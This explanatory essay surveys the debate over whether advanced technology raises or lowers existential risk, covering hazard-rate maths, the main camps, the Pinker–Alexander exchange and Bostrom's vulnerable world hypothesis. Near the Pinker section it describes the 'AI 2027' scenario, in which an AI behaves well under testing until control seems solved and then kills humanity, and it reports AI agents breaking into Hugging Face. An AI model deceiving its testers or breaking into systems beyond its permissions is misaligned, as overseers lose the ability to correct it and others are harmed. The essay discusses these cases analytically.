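# Does Advanced Technology Reduce or Increase Existential Risk? The Competing Views and Their Evidence

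## What the disagreement is about

Economists, philosophers and people who build technology disagree about whether technical progress makes a civilisation-ending catastrophe more or less likely. The question is hard because the same technology can protect people or endanger them. Vaccine makers engineer viruses to prevent disease, and a weapons programme could use the same ability to make a pathogen that spreads faster or kills more of the people it infects. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economics paper, treats both uses as features of one overall level of technology: a society where many people can engineer pathogens may also be good at detecting new diseases, developing vaccines and running quarantines. Whether that society is safer than the one before it depends on which effect is larger. Nuclear physics and artificial intelligence raise the same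 difficulty. Technology also affects natural risks, since a civilisation without rockets cannot deflect an asteroid.

### The basic terms

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord described two forms such a loss could take without extinction: a collapse so severe that the survivors remain foragers forever, and a totalitarian regime that takes over the whole world and never loses power. Catastrophic risk is a wider term. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) applies it to harms on the scale of several million deaths, or of severe disruption to the global order, and counts existential risk as a subset. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic, but it would be existential only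 if humanity never recovered.

Natural risk comes from events such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, and anthropogenic risk comes from human activity. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that natural existential risk is below one in 870,000 per year, or about one in 8,700 per century. The estimate is based on the long record of natural disasters and the survival of other mammal species. In Ord's view, anthropogenic risk first exceeded this natural level with the atomic bomb.

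In the mathematics of survival, the hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over a period. If it equals X, the probability of surviving that period is e to the power of minus X.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner adopt a present-day hazard rate of 0.1% a year from the economist Nicholas Stern. At that rate, the cumulative risk over 100 years is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. The probability of survival is e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%, which leaves a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. (It is slightly less than 10% because a catastrophe can only strike a civilisation that still exists.) Over 1,000 years, the cumulative risk is 1 and the chance of catastrophe is 63%. The 0.1% is an assumption rather than a measurement, and much of the later argument is about whether it is roughly right.

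### Three questions that people often confuse

People who claim that technology makes the world more dangerous may be addressing any of three questions, and the answers can differ. The first is whether the risk of existential catastrophe in a given year, called the hazard rate, is higher than it would be with less advanced technology. The second is whether technology raises the chance that such a catastrophe ever happens. The third is whether developing technology faster or slower would change that chance.

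Developing technology can raise the risk of catastrophe per year for a time and still lower the risk over all time. In a hypothetical comparison, one civilisation stops developing technology and faces a 0.05% risk each year from then on. Another continues, faces a 0.2% risk each year for a century, and then reaches a level of technology at which the risk is almost zero. Over the first hundred years, the advancing civilisation has an 18% chance of catastrophe, against about 5% for the stagnant one. After four hundred years, both have faced the same cumulative risk of about 18%. The stagnant civilisation's risk keeps growing after that, and its destruction is almost certain given enough time, while the advancing one has an 82% chance of lasting indefinitely.

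So two people may both be right if one believes that technology has made the present more dangerous and the other believes that only more technology can make the future safe. But the example assumes two things that people dispute, that a safe level of technology exists and that humanity can reach it. The "time of perils" hypothesis is that risk is unusually high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period.

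Answering the other two questions does not settle how fast to develop advanced technology. A person who thinks it is the only route to safety may still want to develop it slowly, and someone who thinks new technology brings mostly danger may see no benefit in delay because the same dangers would arrive later anyway.

It also matters which technologies speed up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main results concern a balanced acceleration of all technology, and they grant that supporting vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may well do more against pandemics than any change in the overall pace. People who favour differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, have no single answer to whether technology should advance faster or slower.

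How fast to develop AI is now a practical question. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research foundation, called for delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

### State risk and transition risk

How much speed matters depends on where the risk comes from. State risk accumulates for as long as a dangerous technology or condition exists. For example, each year that nuclear arsenals stand ready brings another chance of deliberate or accidental war, so if the yearly risk is constant, twenty years carry about twice the cumulative risk of ten.

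Transition risk comes from developing a new technology, regardless of how long people then live with it. An example is the first test of a device whose effects nobody fully understands. The danger ends when the test does, and delaying the test by ten years does not in itself change the risk. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner gave the more realistic examples of a frontier virology laboratory and an AI with unknown but immediate effects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who seems to have originated the distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), called this kind of risk "step risk". The term "transition risk" is Ord's, according to a note to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*.

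A state risk is a standing reason to hurry, provided that the next state is safer. A transition risk creates no presumption for or against delay, according to EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*. Delay helps only if people use the time to make the transition less dangerous. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes the resulting trade-off for superintelligence. Each year of delay gives researchers more time to make the AI safe, but it also leaves humanity exposed for another year to nuclear war, asteroids and other dangers that a safe superintelligence might have prevented.

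Suppose, for illustration, that the standing risk is 0.1% a year, and that a new device would end it if all goes well but carries a 5% chance of catastrophe when switched on. Waiting ten years adds about one percentage point of standing risk. For someone who cares only about survival, the wait is worthwhile if ten years of research would reduce the 5% to below about 4%. If the standing risk is instead 1% a year, waiting ten years adds about nine and a half points, which is more than the device's entire risk, so no amount of research could justify the wait. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, he found fast progress in computer hardware undesirable largely because of a similar comparison, in which he judged the risk of staying in the present state to be low relative to the risk of the step to advanced AI.

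Natural risks are typically state risks, and AI is perhaps the clearest case of a transition risk, but some man-made risks are also state risks, such as those from nuclear arsenals. Many technologies carry both kinds of risk. An experiment that creates a new pathogen poses a transition risk, and the world then remains in a risky state for as long as thousands of laboratories could repeat the experiment. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about virology and still disagree about how fast it should advance, because one is thinking of the experiment and the other of the world that follows it.

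### The camps

Techno-optimists hold that technological progress is the main source of human welfare and solves more problems than it creates. The best-known statement of this view is "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published in October 2023, but the view is much older. Andreessen had called fears of existential risk overblown in an essay on AI earlier that year, according to *The AI safety debate is confusing*, Texas Public Radio's September 2026 guide to the factions.

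Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022. Its founding text, "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets", is a newsletter post published that year under the pseudonyms Beff Jezos and bayeslord. Its followers want companies and researchers to develop technology, especially AI, as fast as possible. Texas Public Radio places them close to the American "tech right", who want the same speed but put more weight on staying ahead of China.

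Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen gave progress studies its name in July 2019, in the *Atlantic* article "We Need a New Science of Progress". The movement's members study the causes of scientific, technological and economic progress and want more of it. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, an exchange with the editor Clara Collier, Jason Crawford, one of the movement's leading writers, said that members see progress as fragile and are motivated partly by its slowdown over roughly the last fifty years.

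Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, set out defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He wants to speed up technologies that favour defence and do not concentrate power, whereas supporters of e/acc want to speed up almost all technologies.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Longtermists, in and around the movement, hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. They rank existential risk near the top of their concerns because extinction would eliminate that future. Their central founding text on technology is *The Precipice* (2020), in which Ord argues that humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself.

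Many people belong to none of these groups. Texas Public Radio's guide also covers AI critics who care about present harms such as bias and surveillance, and populists on the American right who worry about jobs and the political power of technology companies.

Many others hold views from several camps. Buterin put "techno-optimism" in the title of his essay. Ord told Fitch that the overall benefits of technology have far exceeded its everyday risks. Collier called many effective altruists "temporarily embarrassed techno-optimists". Crawford, on the other side of an exchange with Collier, wants developers to test AI models thoroughly before release but opposes licences for training them.

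Crawford had earlier tried to locate the disagreement in *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*, where he pictured humanity in a car on a highway. Both movements, he wrote, agree that the trip is good and that going faster would be better as long as the car does not crash. People who work on existential risk want better steering before anyone accelerates, while progress writers think the car is already slowing down and want to fix that first. One of the effective altruists who replied found it hard to tell whether faster technology in general raises or lowers existential risk, and another argued for delay in synthetic biology in particular, but neither called for a halt to progress as such.

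Bostrom is harder to classify than any of them. His writings gave longtermists much of their vocabulary, including "existential risk" and "differential technological development". Yet in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) concluded that for people now alive, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for the benefits superintelligence could bring them. He did not say that he had changed sides on existential risk, and in the paper's online version he warns that he left out the question of which timing would minimise it.

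### The kinds of evidence

Nobody can settle these questions by experiment. Ord told Fitch that a scientist might need a thousand trials to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-hundred event precisely, but an existential catastrophe would leave nobody to run another trial. People therefore have to argue from indirect evidence, and each kind is relevant to a different part of the problem.

Arguments from principle can show what would have to be true for technology to be safe or dangerous on balance, for instance that defenders learn as fast as attackers. They seldom show how much technology raises or lowers the risk. Economists can use models to derive how faster or slower technological progress would change cumulative risk, but the results are only as reliable as the models' assumption about how the hazard rate depends on technology and safety spending.

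The historical record gives actual frequencies, but its length varies: it is very long for asteroids and volcanoes, covers about eighty years for nuclear weapons, and does not exist for machines that nobody has built. Studies of attack and defence look at one technology at a time and can show whether it favours attackers or defenders, but adding up the gains across all technologies is a separate problem. Evidence about treaties, regulators, markets and companies helps show whether societies actually buy the safety they could afford, as some of the economic models assume.

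Forecasts and expert surveys estimate the likelihood of events that have no precedent, and the models use some of these estimates as inputs. For example, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) derives its key parameter, the extra yearly risk of death during a time of perils, from predictions about pandemics made in a forecasting contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. If the forecasts are wrong, the model is wrong in the same direction, so its agreement with them does not independently confirm them.

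## The case from principle that technology makes humanity safer

Writers who expect technology to make humanity safer give different reasons, and a reader can accept one and reject the others. David Deutsch relies on a claim about what knowledge can do, Marc Andreessen on markets, the e/acc writers on physics, and the progress-studies writers on how people became safer in the past.

### Deutsch: a society that stops learning will fail

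In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, argues that people with the right knowledge can bring about any physical change that the laws of nature don't forbid. If nobody could ever produce some change, whatever they knew, he reasons that this regularity would itself be a law of nature. No law forbids deflecting an asteroid or stopping a plague, so on his view people who die of such things die because somebody didn't know enough.

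He also holds that problems are inevitable, partly because every solution creates new ones. His argument about survival then runs:

1. People can avert any danger that the laws of nature allow them to avert, if they have the right knowledge.
2. Dangers that nobody foresaw will keep arriving.
3. A static society, meaning one that has stopped creating knowledge, will eventually meet a danger it does not know how to avert.
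4. Therefore only a society that keeps creating knowledge can last indefinitely.

Easter Island is one of Deutsch's examples. Its inhabitants went on making statues while their forest disappeared, and he thinks they failed because they could not invent another way to live, rather than because they used too much, which is the usual explanation. He also rejects the idea that nature is a safe place to fall back on. Nearly every species that has ever existed is extinct, and a person without clothes or fire would probably not survive a winter night in Oxfordshire.

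The conclusion follows from the premises, but "eventually" could be a very long time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the survival of *Homo sapiens* alone to estimate that natural extinction risk is probably below one in 87,000 a year, a more cautious limit than the one given earlier. Even at that rate, a static society that faced only natural risks could expect to last about 87,000 years. Deutsch's argument is stronger against stopping technological progress now than against never having started it, because a society that froze its technology today would also face the danger of its nuclear arsenals and might never learn how to live with them safely.

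A soluble problem also may not be solved in time. If a pathogen reaches most of the world's people in four months and a vaccine takes ten, the vaccine is achievable in Deutsch's sense but arrives too late. The premises don't cover how quickly dangers and solutions appear, and Deutsch doesn't claim that they do. By optimism he means the view that failures come from a lack of knowledge, and he doesn't promise that the knowledge will come soon enough. When the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation even odds of surviving this century, Deutsch objected that nobody can work out such odds, because they depend on knowledge that people have yet to create. If he is right, nobody can be confident of a good outcome either.

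His best reply is that a shortage of time is a reason to learn faster. He argues that people who advise caution wrongly assume existing knowledge is safe enough, since ships of well-tried design also sink. General knowledge is especially useful because it helps against dangers nobody has thought of. For example, scientists had worked on messenger RNA for decades, often with other diseases in mind, before companies used it to produce covid vaccines within a year.

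But attackers can use new knowledge too. Deutsch expects open societies to stay ahead of their enemies, because people who suppress criticism are slow to correct their own mistakes. That seems plausible for a long contest between states, but it is less reassuring when a lone attacker can copy a published method and needs to discover almost nothing himself. Deutsch also says that the harm from an innovation is finite and the good potentially unlimited, provided that the innovation does not destroy the growth of knowledge. An existential catastrophe would destroy that growth, so an innovation that caused one would fall under his exception.

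AI creates a further difficulty for Deutsch. His first premise applies to any mind that can create knowledge, so if a machine could do so, it could also work out how to overcome human defences. In a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, he argued that such a machine would be a person, and that the contest between good and bad ideas would continue whatever the hardware. His answer works only if a machine able to create knowledge would also be open to moral argument, which does not follow from the physics.

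### Andreessen: markets find the solutions, and delay kills

Andreessen lists Deutsch among the "patron saints" of "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" and turns Deutsch's claim about what is possible into a prediction. VentureBeat summed up the manifesto as the belief that technological progress, powered by free markets, will invariably make society better. Andreessen's evidence is a list of problems and the inventions people made in response: the Green Revolution for starvation, electric light for darkness, and vaccines for pandemics.

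He believes that technology can solve any material problem, including those that earlier technology caused, and that free markets find the solutions better than planners do because prices and profits direct effort to where people want it. He argues that because people die while they wait for these solutions, slowing technology kills people. He applies this to AI, saying it is a form of murder when people die because an AI that would have saved them was delayed.

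Andreessen expects humanity to have a very long future. Jones (2023) quotes him predicting a population of 50 billion or more, and then far more as people settle other planets. He says little about how that future might be lost. He lists "existential risk" among enemy ideas and treats fear of technology as a myth that survives in stories about Frankenstein, Oppenheimer and the Terminator. Hagy (2023) set out to explain that passage in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ says the myth of Frankenstein*. Andreessen had given his reasons in a June 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". He argued that AI is code that people write, own and control, and that evolution has given it no drives, so expecting it to want to kill anyone is a category error.

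Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, disputed Andreessen's claim that he is not a utopian. Meyer's criticism seems fair where Andreessen says that technology can solve *every* material problem. A list of solved problems cannot support that claim, because people could compile the list only if no problem had already destroyed civilisation.

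A high average benefit does not show that the next technology is worth the risk. If a hundred new technologies arrived one after another, each with a 99% chance of making everyone richer and a 1% chance of ending civilisation, each would look like an excellent bet by the usual standards. But the chance of surviving all hundred would be 0.99^100, or about 37%, and the survivors would have seen only benefits.

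Markets also work badly for this kind of risk. A company that sells a dangerous product normally loses customers and pays damages, so it has a reason to be careful. After an existential catastrophe, there would be no customers to lose and no courts to award damages. The company's owners would collect the profit if all went well but bear only a tiny share of the loss if it did not.

Andreessen's strongest reply is that caution also harms people. He blames the precautionary principle, under which people hold back a technology until they know it is safe, for stopping the spread of civilian nuclear power, and calls that perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. This is a good reply to anyone who counts only the risks of going ahead, but he does not compare the harm from delay with the harm it might prevent. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously,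 that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths. A year's delay would then result in six million more deaths. In a world of 8.2 billion people, the delay would still save more of those now alive than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. The threshold is higher if AI would save more people, and lower for anyone who also cares about future generations. Andreessen is right if delay would not make AI any safer, but the number of lives that past inventions saved cannot show whether it would.

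### Effective accelerationism: following a tendency of nature

The e/acc writers start from thermodynamics. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified Beff Jezos, co-author of "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets", as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Alphabet and had since founded a computer-chip company. The argument of the "Notes" is roughly this:

1. Matter that receives a steady supply of energy tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use more of it.
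2. Life, intelligence and capitalism are successive products of this tendency.
3. Civilisations that go along with it, by growing more intelligent and using more energy, will outlast those that resist.
4. Therefore people should help it along, above all by building AI.

The first premise draws on the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter driven by an outside source of energy is likely to end up in arrangements whose formation absorbed and dissipated a lot of energy. England offered this as a possible account of how lifelike structures arise. It falls far short of a law that intelligence must keep growing, since hurricanes also dissipate a lot of energy without becoming intelligent.

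The "Notes" declare no particular loyalty to biological life, and they describe part of the movement, including Jezos, as post-humanists who think intelligence will have to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars. They tell readers not to worry that unconscious machines might replace conscious beings, arguing that conscious ones would win the competition, but they do not establish this. Even if that is true, a future in which conscious machines thrive and people have died out would count as human extinction, so an e/acc writer may be promising the survival of something other than humanity.

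The origins of these ideas make the ambiguity clearer, because they show that people can agree completely about how fast technology should advance and still disagree about whether humans should survive. Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, described capitalism and technology as a single process that feeds on itself and escapes human control. He wrote in the essay "Meltdown" that nothing human would make it out of the near future, and he did not mean it as a reason to stop. Andreessen borrows Land's term "techno-capital machine" and names Land, Jezos and bayeslord as patron saints alongside Deutsch. But he also calls human beings "the apex predator", in a line Jones quotes, and wants there to be billions more of them.

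A tendency is not worth favouring just because it is natural. Ageing is natural, and accelerationists are among the people keenest to resist it. The growth of intelligence would need no help if it were certain, and otherwise its supporters have to explain why it would be good. The forecast is also too broad in scale to show that humanity would survive, because energy use across the galaxy could grow for millions of years after a machine civilisation had replaced humanity this century.

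The e/acc writers can reply that their argument is about power as well as what is good. If one country or company holds back, its rivals will build the technology anyway and shape the future. This is a serious argument against one party slowing down alone, but it would apply equally to an arms race that everyone loses. The e/acc writers still have to show that humanity would survive the race, and their premises give no reason to think it would.

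### Progress studies: safety is something people make

In his 2022 essay "Towards a Philosophy of Safety", Jason Crawford treats safety as an achievement and a part of progress, like speed or comfort. Deaths from infection, fire and famine became less likely because people built sewers, developed vaccines, fitted sprinklers and improved crops. This work took money, science and competent organisations. A stagnating society has less of each to use against the next danger, so, on this view, stagnation is itself dangerous.

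Progress writers often add that people tend to become more tolerant and more willing to compromise as incomes rise, but that politics turns harsher when growth stops, because one group can then gain only at another's expense. The economist Benjamin Friedman defended this premise in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005). If harsher politics makes war more likely, stagnation raises existential risk even if nobody invents a new weapon.

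In April 2020 the movement's founders, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, tried to improve safety themselves by starting Fast Grants with the bioengineer Patrick Hsu. The three thought ordinary grant-making was too slow for an emergency, so they promised scientists working on covid a funding decision within 48 hours. The project is a small example of Crawford's point, since without modern virology there would have been no covid researchers to fund.

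Unlike Andreessen, Crawford thinks safety takes deliberate effort. In an essay on how factories became safer, he gave much of the credit to workers' compensation laws, which made employers pay for injuries and so gave them a reason to prevent accidents. But his history is hard to apply to existential risk. Engineers learned to build safe boilers after many had exploded, and regulators learned which drugs were dangerous after patients had died, whereas an existential catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it.

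Crawford accepts this, and concludes that people need to get better at foresight as technology becomes more powerful. Many dangers cause smaller incidents that can serve as warnings. A laboratory leak that infects three people can lead to better laboratories, and a nuclear false alarm can lead to better procedures. Learning from small failures works well if large failures resemble them and come later. It would fail for a technology whose first serious accident was an existential catastrophe. Progress writers and longtermists disagree mainly about whether any such technology exists.

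In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), Cowen argued that societies should aim for the highest rate of economic growth they can sustain. He stressed "sustain" because growth that ends in ruin is worth little. In a March 2023 blog post about AI, he wrote that nobody could foresee its consequences, just as nobody had foreseen those of the printing press, and that extinction was only one of a great many remote possibilities. He favoured going ahead because he thought standing still was impossible.

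The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days that Cowen had moved from "we cannot predict anything" to "it will probably be fine". If astronomers saw an enormous alien starship approaching the Earth, he argued, the outcome would be about as uncertain as possible, and people would still be right to worry. Alexander is surely right that uncertainty is no reason to expect safety. Cowen's better point is that refusing AI would also have unpredictable results, because the world will change even without it.

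### Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026 Alexander began another quarrel about progress by challenging Steven Pinker on X to a public debate. Pinker is the Harvard psychologist whose *Enlightenment Now* (2018) defended progress and made light of AI catastrophe. Six days later he declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker 2026), saying that such debates are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses human bodies as raw material. Alexander answered with his own open letter, and Pinker wrote a much longer reply in November.

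Pinker's central argument is that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He thinks people who fear superintelligence instead imagine intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He had made a similar case to the writer Richard Hanania in the exchange that became Hanania's *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*. Hanania wondered whether disputes about *g*, the general factor behind IQ scores, had led people to place animals, humans and machines on one scale.

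Alexander thinks something like that scale exists. He cites studies that found a general factor of ability in rats and primates. For AI, he relies on work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that one factor explains about 80% of the differences in models' scores on benchmarks as varied as grammar, trivia and software engineering. But he says his case does not depend on any theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is better than GPT-2 at everything, that the process that produced the improvement is still running, and that nobody has given a good reason why it should stop just short of human ability. He grants that current systems are uneven, but says that if they keep improving, they will eventually overtake people even at the tasks they now do relatively badly.

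Alexander illustrates the point with a 2017 joke paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues "proved" that machines can never be larger than humans. They noted that size has many dimensions: a snake is long but not tall. Yet a cruise ship is still bigger than a person, and Alexander thinks that "smarter" is likewise vague only in close cases.

He also holds Pinker's past doubts against him. In a 2022 debate, Pinker and the psychologist Gary Marcus were among those who doubted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do this easily. In 2023 Pinker doubted that the models would improve exponentially. He now admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news summary of his letter.

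Alexander has the stronger argument on this point, because a mechanism can be good at some things and bad at others and still beat its makers at everything that matters. But his evidence comes mostly from tests that can be run entirely on a computer. It does not show how quickly a machine could learn things that require physical work to discover, such as growing cells or building a factory, which is the limit Pinker has in mind. That speed affects how much warning people would get and how much an AI could do before they noticed.

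Pinker also argues that the doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. In *Enlightenment Now*, he argues at length that being intelligent is different from wanting something, and that humans want power because they evolved to. This works against the claim that intelligence necessarily brings ambition. It works less well against "AI 2027", the scenario that Alexander wrote with the AI Futures Project and that Pinker (2026) quotes with open disbelief in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* In one of its endings, the AI cures most diseases and ends poverty before killing everyone with biological weapons. It kills them because they have become "too much of an impediment" to its other goals, not because it wants to conquer them.

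In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker also argued that it was absurd to think people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. By 2026, IT之家 reports, he admitted that he had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly, and said that many of the people driving the race came from the group that had been warning about it. This is a large concession, because his earlier confidence depended on developers being careful engineers.

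The two men are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and he wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, legal accountability and human control. Alexander, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three, wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) is a satirical verdict on the exchange, in which the umpire gives Pinker a point for calling Alexander's probabilities "moods with decimal points" but complains that both men think AI is dangerous and want to regulate it without banning it.

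Other defenders of technology hold views close to Pinker's. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal by two longtime critics of environmental predictions of catastrophe, expresses doubt that AI will act on motives of its own. It finds little evidence of such motives even in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. But it acknowledges that software can do terrible damage without motives, and it predicts that the new risks will look much like old ones, with remedies already close at hand.

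Ordinary safety engineering depends on tests that show how a system will behave once people rely on it. A bridge behaves the same way whether or not it is being inspected. The AI in "AI 2027", however, passes every test because it behaves well until its makers believe they have solved the problem of controlling it. If real systems cannot deceive their testers in this way, Pinker's programme of testing, oversight and correction could make AI safe, as earlier engineers made boilers and aircraft safe. If they can, developers may not see clear evidence of failure until they can no longer correct it.

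## The case from principle that technology makes humanity less safe

Most writers who think technology has made humanity less safe argue that people gained the power to destroy civilisation before they learned how to live safely with that power. They agree that technology has also made people healthier, richer and freer.

### Power without wisdom

The astronomer Carl Sagan coined the term "time of perils" in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He imagined the same history repeating on many planets. Life appears, intelligence evolves, and within a very short time the inhabitants discover laws of nature that let them save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations limit what they allow themselves to do and come through safely, while others perish.

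In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a war that killed everybody would be many times worse than one that killed 99% of humanity, because the surviving 1% could have descendants for millions of years. In *On What Matters* (2011), he called the present "the hinge of history" and wrote that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if people acted wisely over the next few centuries.

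In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who is strong enough to do serious harm but has not yet learned prudence. The argument the three men share is roughly this:

1. Technology keeps increasing the damage that people can do.
2. People's ability to restrain themselves and cooperate grows more slowly.
3. While power is ahead of wisdom, the hazard rate is high.
4. If wisdom catches up in time, the hazard rate will fall and stay low.

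A period this dangerous can't last long, whether it ends in catastrophe or in lower risk. If the risk stays at 20% per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is 0.8^10, or about 11%. This calculation doesn't show that the risk will fall, and a person could accept the first three steps and reject the fourth.

"Wisdom" is the vaguest word in the argument. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the Vanderbilt University philosopher David Thorstad complains that neither Sagan nor Ord says much about what it consists of, why it should grow quickly, or how it would make people safe. He considers one candidate, political unity. A country with 5% of the world's people has a reason to protect that 5%. If the whole world acted as one country, it would have twenty times as many people to protect, so it might care about twenty times as much. Thorstad thinks a lasting escape from danger would take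 a far larger change. Going from a 20% risk per century to 0.01%, for example, would require a two-thousandfold reduction. His calculation is rough, because caring twenty times as much could reduce the risk by more or less than a factor of twenty. But he is right that Sagan and Ord haven't explained how the fourth step would happen.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls and none has been black, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. They can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

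The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, it states that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is the present world order, and it has three features:

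1. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that almost everyone condemns.
2. The world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems, especially where countries' vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

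Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, so the hypothesis could be true even if no technology will ever cause an existential catastrophe. He mentions a stricter version for readers who care only about existential catastrophes.

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. A Type-1 vulnerability exists when mass destruction becomes too easy, as in his example of "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb later turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to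 keep quiet without telling them why, and other people would soon have had the same idea. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. Among 8.2 billion people, that is more than 8,000 attackers, each able to destroy a city alone.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have the means to devastate civilisation and a strong reason to use them. The Cold War became more stable once each superpower had missile submarines that could survive an attack and strike back. If both sides could have tracked submarines easily but not detected missile launches, whoever attacked first would have escaped almost unharmed. Fear that the other side would attack first could then have started a war neither side wanted.

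A Type-2b vulnerability arises when a great many people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful and the combined harm is devastating. Bostrom's example is a world whose climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than ours, so that ordinary driving and farming warm it by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C.

Type-0 covers accidents that even careful and well-coordinated people would cause, because the technology has a hidden danger. For example, a physics experiment might start a reaction that converts the whole Earth into "strange matter". Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Before the first atomic test, scientists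 had also calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and luckily they were right.

How much safer people would be if they grew wiser, as Sagan hoped, depends on the type of risk. If a few governments are the danger, a change in their attitudes could make everyone much safer. But if any of 8,000 people could destroy civilisation alone, it would hardly help if the average person became more prudent. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. His reason is that nobody knows whether devastation would take one such person, a hundred or ten thousand, and each order of magnitude seems about equally likely. Halving a number reduces it by 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty covers four orders, the risk falls by 0.3/4, or about 7.5%.

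### Does the urn leave out protection?

One objection is that inventions, unlike balls in an urn, affect one another. If protective inventions keep up with dangerous ones, as David Deutsch would expect, inventing faster might be the safest thing to do.

Bostrom accepts that his metaphor of drawing balls from an urn is limited, and suggests imagining elastic bands between some of the balls, so that drawing one pulls out others. For him, a vulnerability opens when people discover a dangerous capability and closes when they can stop the damage at a reasonable cost. He worries partly that a weapon may arrive before the defence against it. There may also be no adequate defence, as is perhaps the case for nuclear explosions.

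Some protective inventions are dangerous themselves. A spacecraft that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. According to Thorstad, Ord opposes research on deflection because large asteroids threaten the Earth so rarely that misuse of the technology would be the greater risk.

Still, the objection is strong. The hypothesis concerns everything people can do at a given level of technology, including defending themselves, so anyone who expects defences to keep pace is denying the hypothesis. The urn metaphor gives no reason to think they are wrong, and only evidence about particular weapons and defences could.

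Another objection is that nobody knows how many black balls there are, or whether there are any. Bostrom agrees that this is an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. The good record so far is only weak evidence against rare black balls. If one major invention in 10,000 were a black ball, a civilisation would have a 90% chance of finding none in its first 1,000 major inventions, and an 86% chance of finding at least one in the next 20,000. However, the supply of possible inventions may also run out before anybody finds a black ball.

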